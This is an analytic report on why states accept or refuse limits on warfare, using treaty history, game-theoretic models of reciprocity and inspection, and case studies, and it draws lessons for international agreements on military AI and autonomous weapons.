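# Why states accept some limits on war and refuse others, and what follows for AI agreements

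## Humanitarian law, weapons bans and the question for AI

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, restricts how armies may fight and protects people who are not fighting or have stopped, such as civilians, the wounded and prisoners. Governments began writing these rules into multilateral treaties in 1864, with a Geneva convention on wounded soldiers, and practically every state today belongs to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. States also banned blinding lasers before anyone used them in battle. Other limits on war have done much worse. States have never managed a lasting limit on bombing or on submarines, and several of the largest military powers stayed out of the ban on anti-personnel landmines. What separates the rules that nearly all states accept from the ones they refuse or drop?

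### Conduct, weapons and numbers

Lawyers distinguish between methods and means of warfare. The *Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* defines methods as the tactics or strategy that a side uses, and means as its weapons. A rule against killing prisoners concerns methods, while a weapons ban concerns means because it forbids using a named kind of weapon, and often making or holding it as well. The basic rules of conduct are in the Geneva Conventions and their two Additional Protocols of 1977. Most weapons rules are in separate conventions, which are just as binding, according to the Canadian Red Cross' *IHL Treaties and the Regulation of Weapons*.

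In practice the two overlap a good deal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that has promoted and helped draft humanitarian law from the start, treats the choice of weapons as part of that law. The ICRC's *Weapons and disarmament* traces the ban on exploding projectiles to 1868 and the ban on expanding bullets to 1899. Some weapons treaties are conduct rules about one weapon. For example, states that have joined the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons may own them and use them against soldiers, but not against civilians.

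Nuclear weapons are unusual in that a state may lawfully hold them but, in the view of the International Court of Justice, could hardly ever lawfully use them. No universal ban on them exists, but the Court advised in 1996 that humanitarian law applies to them and that using them would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict (ICRC, 2017).

Other agreements limit how many weapons a state may have. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan, which *The Purposes of Arms Control* uses as an example of states seeking advantage through treaties. The New START treaty capped American and Russian nuclear forces. Both are forms of arms control, which covers any agreement that limits the development, number, deployment or use of weapons, including bans. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* distinguishes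 two motives for arms control, strategic stability (fewer reasons for rivals to race or strike first) and humanitarian protection. States mostly agree to limits on numbers for the sake of stability and to conduct rules for humanitarian reasons.

This affects which states will accept a rule. A conduct rule lets every state keep all its weapons, though it may make some of them less useful, whereas a limit on numbers makes the balance of power explicit in the treaty for every military to see.

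### Agreed, ratified, kept

Commentators who call a treaty a success often don't say which kind of success they mean. Delegates may have agreed on a text, a state may have ratified it (formally bound itself to it), or the state's army may be complying, meaning that its behaviour matches the rule for whatever reason. The three often don't occur together.

In 1977, a diplomatic conference adopted Additional Protocol I, a treaty that spelled out the protection of civilians from attack. The conference adopted it by consensus, but the United States, which had helped negotiate it, refused to ratify it. Mantilla (2024), in *From treaty to custom*, examined the delegations' own reports and found that the consensus had been weak from the beginning. The French report described "humanitarian texts masking deep disagreement between participating states", and France did not join the protocol until 2001.

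Poison gas is the standard example of a binding rule that armies broke. States prohibited it at The Hague in 1899, but *How international humanitarian law develops* (2022) notes that it was still widely used in the First World War. However, the ban covered only gas from projectiles, and in its first large gas attack, at Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that this was technically allowable but still count the gas war as a violation. So the ban failed partly because of how it was drafted, rather than because states ignored a rule they understood.

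States can also show restraint without a treaty. During the Cold War, a tacit understanding kept the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from cases like these that legal status has little effect on whether limits hold. They argue that limits hold mainly because of reciprocity, meaning that a state keeps the rule because, and as long as, the other side keeps it.

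Ratification isn't permanent either. ThePrint reported in 2026 on European states leaving the landmine treaty over Russian threats.

Adoption (accepting a rule by vote, signature or ratification) and compliance therefore need separate explanations. Reciprocity might explain very well why armies spare prisoners but hardly explain why their governments signed treaties requiring it.

### Where the rules come from

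States have traditionally made humanitarian law at diplomatic conferences. From 1864 to 1977, in Mantilla's account, the ICRC did the research and preparatory work, and government delegates negotiated and adopted the treaties. Western powers led the majorities until 1949. By the 1970s newly independent states had the votes and used them to extend the law to wars of national liberation. American delegates afterwards advised that at future conferences their country should be "in such a posture that we can get along without an agreement". Since 1977 states have added only one minor treaty to the core of humanitarian law, a 2005 protocol creating a new protective emblem.

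Weapons got a forum of their own. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 is a framework treaty with general provisions, and the actual limits stand in separate protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five:

- fragments that X-rays cannot detect
- mines and booby traps
- incendiary weapons
- blinding lasers
- explosive remnants of war

The CCW runs on a consensus rule, under which any single participating state can block a decision. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, points out that no written provision requires this rule. Delegates adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote, and later meetings treated that as a precedent. UN lawyers said in 1995 that the conference was free to choose another procedure, but it never has. In the four decades Rosert reviews, the members added just one ban on a category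 of weapon, the blinding-laser protocol of 1995. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions had to negotiate them outside the CCW.

Any participating state can block a measure in the CCW, so it produces only measures that no state objected to strongly enough to stop. If those measures are mild, the procedure is part of the reason, and they are only partial evidence of what states want.

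Negotiations outside the CCW have the opposite bias, because the states that choose to take part are those already willing to accept new limits. Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed such a process for autonomous weapons, with a shared commitment to new law, majority voting and a firm deadline. This design almost guarantees a treaty but does nothing to ensure that the reluctant powers will join it.

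The number of states in a treaty can be a misleading measure of its acceptance. By Rosert's figures for January 2021, the landmine ban had 164 parties, while the blinding-laser protocol had 109 of the 125 states in the CCW. Leading military powers never joined the landmine ban, even though it looks more universal by this count. Calling an agreement "near-unanimous" is informative only if the states that agreed include those with the most to lose.

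The UN General Assembly gives every member one vote and needs no consensus, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding and typically "call upon" states to act. A 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed, called upon CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly can, however, adopt a treaty text that a consensus forum has blocked. In 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at its final conference. Days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions (DIPublico, *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*), though the treaty bound only the states that later joined it.

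Governments can also issue political declarations, which are public promises without legal force. After an attempt in the CCW to deal with explosive weapons in towns failed in 2016, Ireland offered to host talks on a declaration instead. (The label does not always settle the legal effect. *A Guide to International Disarmament Law* cites a 1974 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held France to its president's statement that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.)

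Finally, customary law ("general practice accepted as law") can bind states that never ratified a matching treaty. The Lieber Institute's *(Un)customary IHL in the 21st Century* expects it to matter more as new treaties come to look impossible. But it is weak evidence of what states will accept. Mantilla shows that scholars, international judges and the ICRC did much of the work of declaring rules customary, and finds that how far states accept them remains unclear.

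### The hypothesis and its rivals

The explanation tested here is that states almost unanimously support neutral measures, which are rules that leave their relative military and economic positions roughly unchanged. This explanation has two versions with very different implications.

In the first version, every state gives up something it would have liked to use, but the sacrifice is about equal, so no state falls behind its rivals. Such rules could have depth, meaning that they could make states act quite differently than they otherwise would. In the second version, states give up nothing they wanted. The CCW's protocol on undetectable fragments seems to be an example, since Lamberth and Scharre remark that bullets leaving glass shards in the body offer armies no unique value. If only the second version is true, near-unanimity is easy to reach, and a treaty that everyone signs will usually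 change little.

A rule that sets the same terms for every state is not necessarily neutral. Old maritime law required every navy's submarines to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. But a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, so the rule mainly disadvantaged countries that depended on submarines, Germany above all. An unequal ratio of battleships, on the other hand, could in principle be neutral if it froze the existing balance.

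The hypothesis could also become circular. If the only sign that a rule was neutral is that everybody signed it, the hypothesis can't be proved wrong. The judgement about who stood to lose from a rule has to rest on what governments and their armed forces believed beforehand.

Seven other predictors compete with neutrality, most of them in some form in Lamberth and Scharre's survey of past arms control:

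- Low military value, meaning that the weapon adds little to a state's chance of winning, as that state judges it. Lamberth and Scharre lean on this one most. States largely gave up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are far more horrible.
- Horror at the weapon, because it is cruel or cannot spare civilians. The same comparison shows that horror isn't sufficient, though it may tip the balance where little military value is at stake.
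- A clear line. Total bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules allowing some uses. The Soviet-American missile treaties were intricate and worked for a time, but they bound two states in peacetime.
- Ease of verification, that is, of checking that others comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections. The landmine and cluster-munition bans require no formal inspections, so this can't be a strict condition.
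- Few states needed. Two superpowers could settle much of Cold War arms control between them.
- Early timing, before armies rely on the weapon. Blinding lasers fit. But early drafters also guess wrong: in 1907 states prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities without foreseeing how weak air defences would be.
- Organised campaigns by charities, survivors and sympathetic governments. Project Ploughshares argues that negotiating a humanitarian ban can itself lower a weapon's perceived strategic value, as with landmines, which armies once considered indispensable.

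A ban can be neutral among the major powers because none of them loses anything by it, or because they all lose about equally. The first kind of neutrality is nearly the same idea as low military value, and most cases will fit both. Weapons that every major power finds about equally useful could separate neutrality from military value. For those weapons, the equal-loss explanation predicts agreement, while the explanation based on low military value predicts refusal. Campaigns against a weapon may also change how much armies value it, in which case its military value when states sign the ban is partly a result of the process it is supposed to explain.

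### Why AI, and what could count as evidence

Armies are adopting AI while the rules for its use are still unsettled. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC notes that some are already in service, such as shipboard defences against incoming missiles. Existing humanitarian law applies to any use of AI in war, but states disagree about new limits. In November 2026 the CCW's members extended their talks on autonomous weapons by two years without committing to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The ICRC warns that the risks will be far harder to contain once such weapons are widespread, which is again an argument for agreeing limits early. AI also doesn't fit well into the older categories of weapons. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity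 rather than to a discrete weapon, and civilian firms do most of the development, so a broad limit could affect states' relative economic positions as well as their military strength.

Different kinds of evidence on past rules answer different questions. Theorists can work out what self-interested states would accept under stated assumptions, but not whether real governments fit those assumptions. Case histories, especially those that draw on archives, can reveal motives, including ones that governments hid at the time. But there are few cases, and in each one several factors usually predict the same outcome. Statistical studies of many wars can show whether ratification and reciprocity go together with better conduct. It is harder to establish from them whether a treaty caused the restraint, since states may ratify what they already meant to do. Survey experiments are better for identifying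 causes because researchers assign the conditions at random, but their subjects are mostly members of the public rather than the people who command armies.

Votes and negotiating positions are the only direct record of how states view limits on AI. A government gives up very little by voting for a non-binding resolution, so a yes vote is weak evidence that it would accept a treaty. A no vote is probably more informative, because the government accepts the embarrassment of opposing a popular cause and gets no legal protection in return.

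## What theory predicts about advantage, reciprocity and inspection

### Restraint between two rivals

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to build a new weapon, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both build, neither gains an advantage and both are poorer, so each gets 1. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Building is the better choice whatever the rival does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both states build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. A government in this position can sincerely want a limit on arms and still do better by breaking it.

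Arms races last for years, though, which makes restraint possible. Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other building, then builds every year after that. The discount factor, δ, is today's value of a payoff of 1 that arrives next year. At δ = 0.9, holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Cheating brings 4 in the first year and 1 a year after that, which is worth 4 + 9 = 13. With these payoffs, restraint is worth more than cheating for any δ above one third.

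That calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating within a year. If the cheating state instead gets 4 every year until the rival finds out, then at δ = 0.9 restraint is still the better choice when discovery takes ten years, but not when it takes eleven. At δ = 0.5, cheating becomes worthwhile once it can stay hidden for two years.

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and states' fear of one another, expect governments to care about a rival's lead as well, because a state that falls behind today can be defeated later. A simple way to include this is to subtract g times the rival's lead from the state's own payoff, where g measures how much the state minds being behind.

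Suppose a rule limits a weapon that state B relies on more than state A does. If both obey, A gets 3 and B gets 1.5. If both build, each gets 1. B gains from the rule in absolute terms but falls 1.5 behind A. At g = 0.5, B subtracts half of that gap, so the rule is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 to it, less than the 1 it gets from the arms race. B prefers the arms race for any g above one third. Threats and inspectors can't fix this, because they deter cheating on a deal that a state wants, and B doesn't want this one. A rule that gave both states 1.5 would be worth 1.5 to B however much it minded being behind.

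This theoretical case for the neutrality hypothesis has some gaps. Nobody can observe g, and it presumably varies a lot, from high between states that expect to fight each other to near zero between allies, so the argument leaves open how neutral a rule has to be. Neutrality alone also gives states no reason to sign, since they still need some absolute gain, such as money saved or soldiers spared. And neutrality does more to get a rule signed than to get it kept. In the original, perfectly symmetrical game with g = 1, a cheat counts its lead of 4 as a further gain, so restraint needs a δ of at least 5/7 rather than 1/3.

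### Reciprocity in the middle of a war

Armies sometimes keep rules in wartime, even though it looks like the worst setting for reciprocity. The two sides are already trying to hurt each other, and no higher authority can punish either. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, offered an explanation in draft book chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, a seminar series on international law at New York University.

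Morrow treats the laws of war as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no side can do better by changing only its own conduct. This requires a shared expectation of how everyone will act, including after a violation. Usually many different patterns of restraint could sustain themselves, so the two sides need to know which one they are in. On this account, the purpose of treaties is to settle this publicly. A government that ratifies a treaty tells its future enemies that it accepts the limits the treaty sets.

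The IILJ chapters use ice hockey as an example. Professionals in North America fight often, but an unwritten code governs how fights start and stop. Players rarely fight in international hockey, but no such code limits them when they do. A 1987 junior match between Canada and the Soviet Union ended in a brawl so large that officials had to turn off the arena lights.

*Modeling Minutia*, a companion chapter (Morrow 2009), gives the mathematics. It represents a war as a series of battles that continues until one side wins or gives up. Violating a rule raises a side's chance of winning the next battle by r, but the violator also loses d. Without an agreement to respect, a side will violate the rule if winning that battle rather than losing it is worth more to it than d/r. For example, if a violation loses a side 5% of what is at stake in the war and raises its chance of winning the battle by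 10 percentage points, the side will violate only if winning rather than losing the battle is worth more than half of what is at stake in the war.

What happens next depends on who gains:

- If neither side gains from violating, both comply and they need no agreement.
- If only one side gains, reciprocity fails. The other side could threaten to answer in kind, but carrying out the threat would hurt itself, so the threat isn't credible.
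- If each side gains from its own violations but loses more when both violate, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of retaliation can hold them to the rule.

The middle case is the wartime version of the rule that hurts one side more. Reciprocity can't enforce a rule that only one side would gain from breaking, even if both sides care only about their own losses. This result is stronger than the relative-gains argument, which depends on at least one side caring how it fares relative to the other.

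Morrow also predicts that first violations will come either at the very start of a war or later, from the side that is about to win. A side that gains from violating at the outset has no reason to wait. Retaliation deters least when a side is one battle from victory, because a beaten enemy can't retaliate.

Soldiers also break rules on their own account, and Morrow models this separately. Soldiers from the two armies meet in random pairs, and each one either honours the rule or violates it. If both honour it they get 0, and if both violate it they get −1. A soldier who violates alone gets a temptation payoff, minus a personal cost that varies evenly across the army from 0 to 1, and the victim suffers a loss. With a temptation of 0.1 and a loss of 1.1 (illustrative numbers again), his formulas give two stable outcomes. If soldiers expect few violations, about 11% on each side commit them.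 If they expect everyone to violate, they all do, because holding back alone would be worse. If the victim's loss rises to 1.5, only the second outcome remains. Retaliation plays no part in this, since no soldier expects to meet the same enemy twice. Soldiers act on what they expect the other side to do, which is a reason to settle and teach the rules before a war.

Individual violations also make it harder for governments to judge each other. When enemy soldiers shoot men who are surrendering, their government may have ordered it or may have lost control of them. Morrow calls this difficulty "noise". A government that retaliates too readily can start a spiral that neither side wanted, but one that ignores violations gives the enemy no reason to discipline its troops. Rules on gas produce less noise than rules on surrender, because commanders decide whether to use gas and the other side soon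 notices, whereas a frightened infantryman decides in a second whether to accept a surrender. The IILJ chapters therefore predict worse compliance where individuals have more room to act alone, a prediction Morrow tested on data from twentieth-century wars.

This is a persuasive account of compliance, but it explains less about which rules states adopt. Morrow grants that when many rules could sustain themselves, powerful states influence which one is chosen, though he thinks the rule then constrains those states too. He also expects that some governments planning to violate a rule won't ratify it, because ratifying would create an expectation of restraint that they don't want.

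### When a deal can hold without inspectors

Limits on having weapons are harder to check than limits on using them, because a state can hide a weapons programme but can't easily hide a gas attack. The usual explanation for why states so rarely limit their arms is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because it doesn't explain why a state that means to comply doesn't simply let its rival inspect.

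Their model has two states. A wants to prevent an arms build-up and B might attempt one. (They show that similar results hold when both can arm.) In each period:

1. A either offers B a settlement of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly step against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in new arms. An attempt may succeed, in which case everyone learns of it, or it may fail, in which case B can try again later.
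4. After a failed attempt, A may or may not find out that B tried.

Without a deal, B invests, and A either puts up with it or pays for a war or an arms race. Both waste something. In a deal, A offers B better terms for as long as it sees no sign of arming, and withdraws them if it does. A deal without inspectors is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

where

- δ is the discount factor, as before
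- λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded
- k is what an attempt costs B
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from the deal compared with its collapse
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it has the new arms
- V is what B gets if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right-hand side is the temptation. B gives up k for a chance λ of gaining W−V one period later. The left-hand side is what B risks. A can reward B with at most the whole surplus S, since A would be better off without a deal if it gave more. B loses that reward if the attempt succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and A notices.

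The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* contains the derivation, which is short. If B complies, it keeps V + S. If B cheats, it pays k and then gets W with probability λ. Otherwise it gets V if A notices and V + S if A doesn't. B complies when

δ(V + S) ≥ −k + δ[λW + (1−λ)(V + (1−τ)S)]

and cancelling the common terms leaves the condition above.

With the illustrative values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 1, the left-hand side becomes 0.18 + 0.72τ. If the gain from cheating, W−V, is 3, the right-hand side is −0.1 + 0.54 = 0.44, so the deal holds only if τ is at least 0.26/0.72, or about 0.36. If the gain is only 1, the right-hand side is 0.08, and the deal holds even with no detection (τ = 0) because the left-hand side is then 0.18.

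| Gain from cheating (W−V) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.86 |
| 6 | no deal, even if detection is certain |

The detection chance that A needs also depends heavily on the other quantities. In the row with a gain of 3, it nearly doubles to 0.70 if B is a little better at weapons development, so that λ is 0.3. If instead the arms race would be more wasteful, so that S is 2, it falls to about 0.06. The last row of the table arises because B has a one-in-five chance of finishing before A can respond. Coe and Vaynman largely rule this out by assuming short periods, in which λ and k are small. That assumption seems fair for battleships but would be a strong one for a weapon that a state could finish in one quick step.

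The condition also bears on the neutrality hypothesis, because it implies that rules needn't be neutral if the winners can compensate the losers. A deal can restrict B alone and still hold if A makes concessions to B on something else. Two governments can arrange such a trade more easily than 150 can at a conference, which may be why neutrality matters more for universal rules than for bilateral treaties.

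### What inspectors see

If A can't detect enough from outside, B can admit inspectors and so raise τ. But inspectors also learn other things. For example, someone who checks a base for banned missiles also finds out where the guards stand. Such knowledge improves A's prospects in a conflict, and A may then do better by exploiting it than by keeping the deal.

A deal with inspections therefore has to meet two requirements. B has to be transparent enough that cheating doesn't pay, which sets a minimum for τ. And B has to stay secure enough that A isn't tempted to attack, which sets a maximum. Coe and Vaynman express the second requirement as

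1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

where W_A is what A could expect from a conflict while its inspectors have access. The right-hand side is everything there is to divide, which is 10 when δ = 0.9. The left-hand side adds up what each state could get by walking away. As inspections become more intrusive, W_A grows, and eventually no division can satisfy both.

Suppose the minimum is 0.36. A deal is possible if inspections can raise τ to 0.5 before B feels unsafe, but not if B's limit is 0.3, even though both states want one. If inspections did not threaten B's security, some deal would always be possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see cheating at once and be no worse placed to respond than if it had never signed, and both sides would save the cost of arming until then.

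How badly the two requirements clash depends on the weapon and the country. Factories that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are few, large and slow. But a state could quickly turn that material into bombs at many military bases, so checking for this would expose far more. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants has less to lose from inspectors than one where the army runs the factories and guards the ruler.

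The model is also in tension with the finding that total bans hold up better than partial limits. Cheating is worth more under a ban, since a few hidden nuclear weapons matter far more when nobody else has any than when everyone has a hundred. So a ban needs closer monitoring. But a ban also makes cheating easier to recognize, because any weapon found is a violation. Whether this outweighs the greater incentive to cheat probably depends on how much difference a handful of the weapons could make.

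### Battleships, missiles and Iraq

The years between the world wars provide the best comparison, because the same governments discussed several kinds of arms at once. In the Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties, they limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without requiring inspections. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to visibility. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, typically in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any serious cheating. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military production, and conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men that outsiders couldn't count. Inspectors could have checked the factories and the reserves. The Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after 1919, and Britain and France thought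 the supervision had worked. But Britain refused inspections for itself. Its stocks of war material had sunk to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that if inspectors revealed this, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried about what Japan might learn about the Philippines' defences.

The naval treaties are hard to reconcile with the idea that states limit only weapons of low military value, because battleships were the most prized warships of the time. The treaties don't clearly support neutrality either, since Japan had to accept an unequal ratio. They restrained spending on large warships for over a decade, until Japan and Germany abandoned the limits in the 1930s. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to political change in both countries, but a government that had come to mind its inferior position more would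 also have abandoned the limits.

Both superpowers understood the problem with inspections early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things, but would also expose more American secrets. A proposed missile freeze without inspectors failed in 1964, but the similar SALT talks of the early 1970s produced agreed limits, also without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better spy satellites.

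*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives a different reason. It argues that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and pads for space flights and for its nuclear force. By the early 1970s it had put its military missiles in underground silos, and analysts could tell the two apart. In the model, better sensors and more recognisable weapons both raise τ, so the condition can't show which explanation is right. The difference still matters in practice, because governments have to wait for better sensors but can decide for themselves to deploy weapons in a recognisable way.

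The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) shows a way around the security problem. These missiles sat on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of, so the superpowers needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own soil. In the second round of talks it proposed regular access to just one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and then agreed to the treaty.

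Iraq in the 1990s is the opposite case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons.

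Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this clash between transparency and security, Iraq would have opened up to inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their account of Saddam's motives is convincing, but their conclusion about the war is less so. They assume that verified disarmament would have satisfied Washington, but a government already plotting to remove a ruler may want more than disarmament. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

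Coe and Vaynman built the theory and chose the three settings themselves, so the sample is not neutral. But by their estimate, the settings cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The interwar comparison would be persuasive even alone, because the governments and the period were the same and mainly the type of weapon differed.

### Technology with civilian uses

The interwar powers could also have limited their land forces by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody would have had to tell a truck from a troop carrier. The cost to their economies would have been far too high. Coe and Vaynman mention the idea in a footnote and leave such trade-offs for others to study.

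Vaynman and Volpe point out that nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so civilian use alone can't explain why some limits fail. They look instead at distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which tends to increase as it gets cheaper. States need closer inspection when the two versions are hard to tell apart, but high integration makes inspection more dangerous because inspectors also learn about many other things, including trade secrets.

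They sorted 24 technologies into four groups. Some technologies changed group over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | Inspection is risky but states need less of it. Warships, aircraft, artillery (16 cases) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need close inspection and can often accept it. Nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | The "dead zone". Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 (5 cases) |

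Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems. Space technology is their most detailed example because it moved into the zone. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and American officials thought their own intelligence could spot a violation. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans refused. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help would reveal too much.

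This fits the theory well, but only seven cases fall in the two groups with the sharpest predictions. Vaynman and Volpe also sorted the cases themselves, knowing how the talks had turned out, and the date when they reclassify missiles is close to when talks began to succeed. They used intelligence reports from the time, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. For some technologies, such as hypersonic vehicles, they concede that states had little interest in a limit anyway.

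For the neutrality hypothesis, this means a limit can be even-handed and still fail because nobody can check it safely. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and suggest that states regulate behaviour there rather than possession, but a state would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

### Does good compliance mean anything?

In theory, a treaty can survive without inspections either because outsiders can easily see violations or because states would gain little by cheating. The two cases are hard to tell apart because in both, every state complies and none has to be punished.

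Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this into a general objection to what they called the managerial school. This was a group of lawyers and political scientists who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties and rarely punish one another for lapses. Downs and colleagues accepted the observation but not the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. They compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras with 75% fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others and decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that those orchestras switched to easier music.

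States choose their treaties, and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. So a compliance rate means little unless we know the treaty's depth, or how much it requires states to change their behavior. Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% if they had no agreement. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. The threat of a trade war lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even the threat of a permanent trade war can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

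Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the best-known members of the managerial school, reply that most violations aren't calculated. Treaties are often vague, some governments lack the money or officials to carry them out, and circumstances change. If they are right, punishing violators is mostly pointless, and clearer rules, technical help and more openness would do more good. Other scholars stress legitimacy. The lawyer Thomas Franck, as the IILJ chapters summarise him, argues that states feel bound by rules that are clear, consistently applied and part of a wider legal order, partly because they want to be lawful states.

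Both camps can explain why every state keeps a treaty that requires little, so such treaties can't show which camp is right. Demanding rules are more informative. If Downs and colleagues are right, states break these rules when they gain from it and nobody retaliates. If the managerial school is right, violations should come mainly from weak governments and unclear clauses, however strong the temptation. The laws of war should be a hard test for the managerial view, which developed largely around peacetime regulation, because generals who are losing a war don't usually lack technical assistance.

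The objection also applies to adoption. If states choose rules that are easy to follow, a unanimous vote is no better evidence of cooperation than a clean compliance record. We can tell whether states made equal sacrifices or none only from the rule's depth, meaning how far it requires them to depart from what they would have done without it.

### Predictions that the evidence can test

- States that expect a rule to cost them more than their rivals should refuse it, or leave once the rivalry sharpens, unless someone compensates them. Widespread acceptance by the expected losers, without compensation, would count against the neutrality hypothesis.
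- If neutrality matters separately from low military value, states should sometimes agree to limit weapons that they prize.
- In war, armies should keep a rule when both sides could profit from breaking it and each can hurt the other in kind. They should break it when only one side profits.
- Compliance should be worse where individual soldiers can violate a rule on their own, and better where violations need orders from above.
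- First violations should come at the start of a war, or from the side that is close to winning.
- Ratification should be informative about conduct, because some governments that plan to violate a rule will avoid ratifying it. Reciprocity should also work better when both sides have ratified.
- Limits on possessing weapons that matter should succeed only where outsiders can see violations, or where inspectors can check without learning much else. Bans with no verification should mostly cover weapons that armies don't much want.
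- Nearly universal rules should demand little change in behaviour. A rule that almost every state accepted, that forced armies to act differently, and that they kept when breaking it would have paid and gone unpunished, would be strong evidence for the managerial school or for Franck.

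## Case histories of humanitarian law: the wounded, prisoners and civilians

### Wounded soldiers and prisoners

Twelve European states signed the first Geneva Convention in August 1864. Its ten articles required armies to collect and treat the wounded of both sides, and to spare hospitals and medical staff that displayed a red cross on a white background. Armies gave up very little by obeying, because a badly wounded man is already out of the battle and letting him die gains them almost nothing. Every general also expected to leave some of his own wounded in enemy hands, and strong and weak armies were in much the same position. The neutrality hypothesis and the explanation based on low military value both account for this case easily.

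Prisoners are more expensive because they need food, guards and shelter. A 1929 convention, which extended earlier rules from The Hague, required captors to feed prisoners to the same standard as their own depot troops. It also banned reprisals against prisoners and let neutral representatives visit the camps. In return, a government could hope for decent treatment of its own captured men, and enemy soldiers who expected to survive captivity would surrender sooner. In any particular war, the side that took more prisoners had more people to feed, but governments couldn't know which side that would be when they signed the convention, so the rule was roughly neutral at that point.

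Japan signed the prisoner convention but never ratified it, and its military officials explained why in 1934. Japanese soldiers were expected to die rather than surrender, so the officials thought that only Japan's enemies would benefit. They also worried that enemy bomber crews who could count on good treatment would fly one-way missions, doubling their range. This is good evidence for the neutrality hypothesis, because the officials judged in advance that the rule would hurt Japan more than its enemies, and Japan then refused it. The Soviet Union also did not join the convention.

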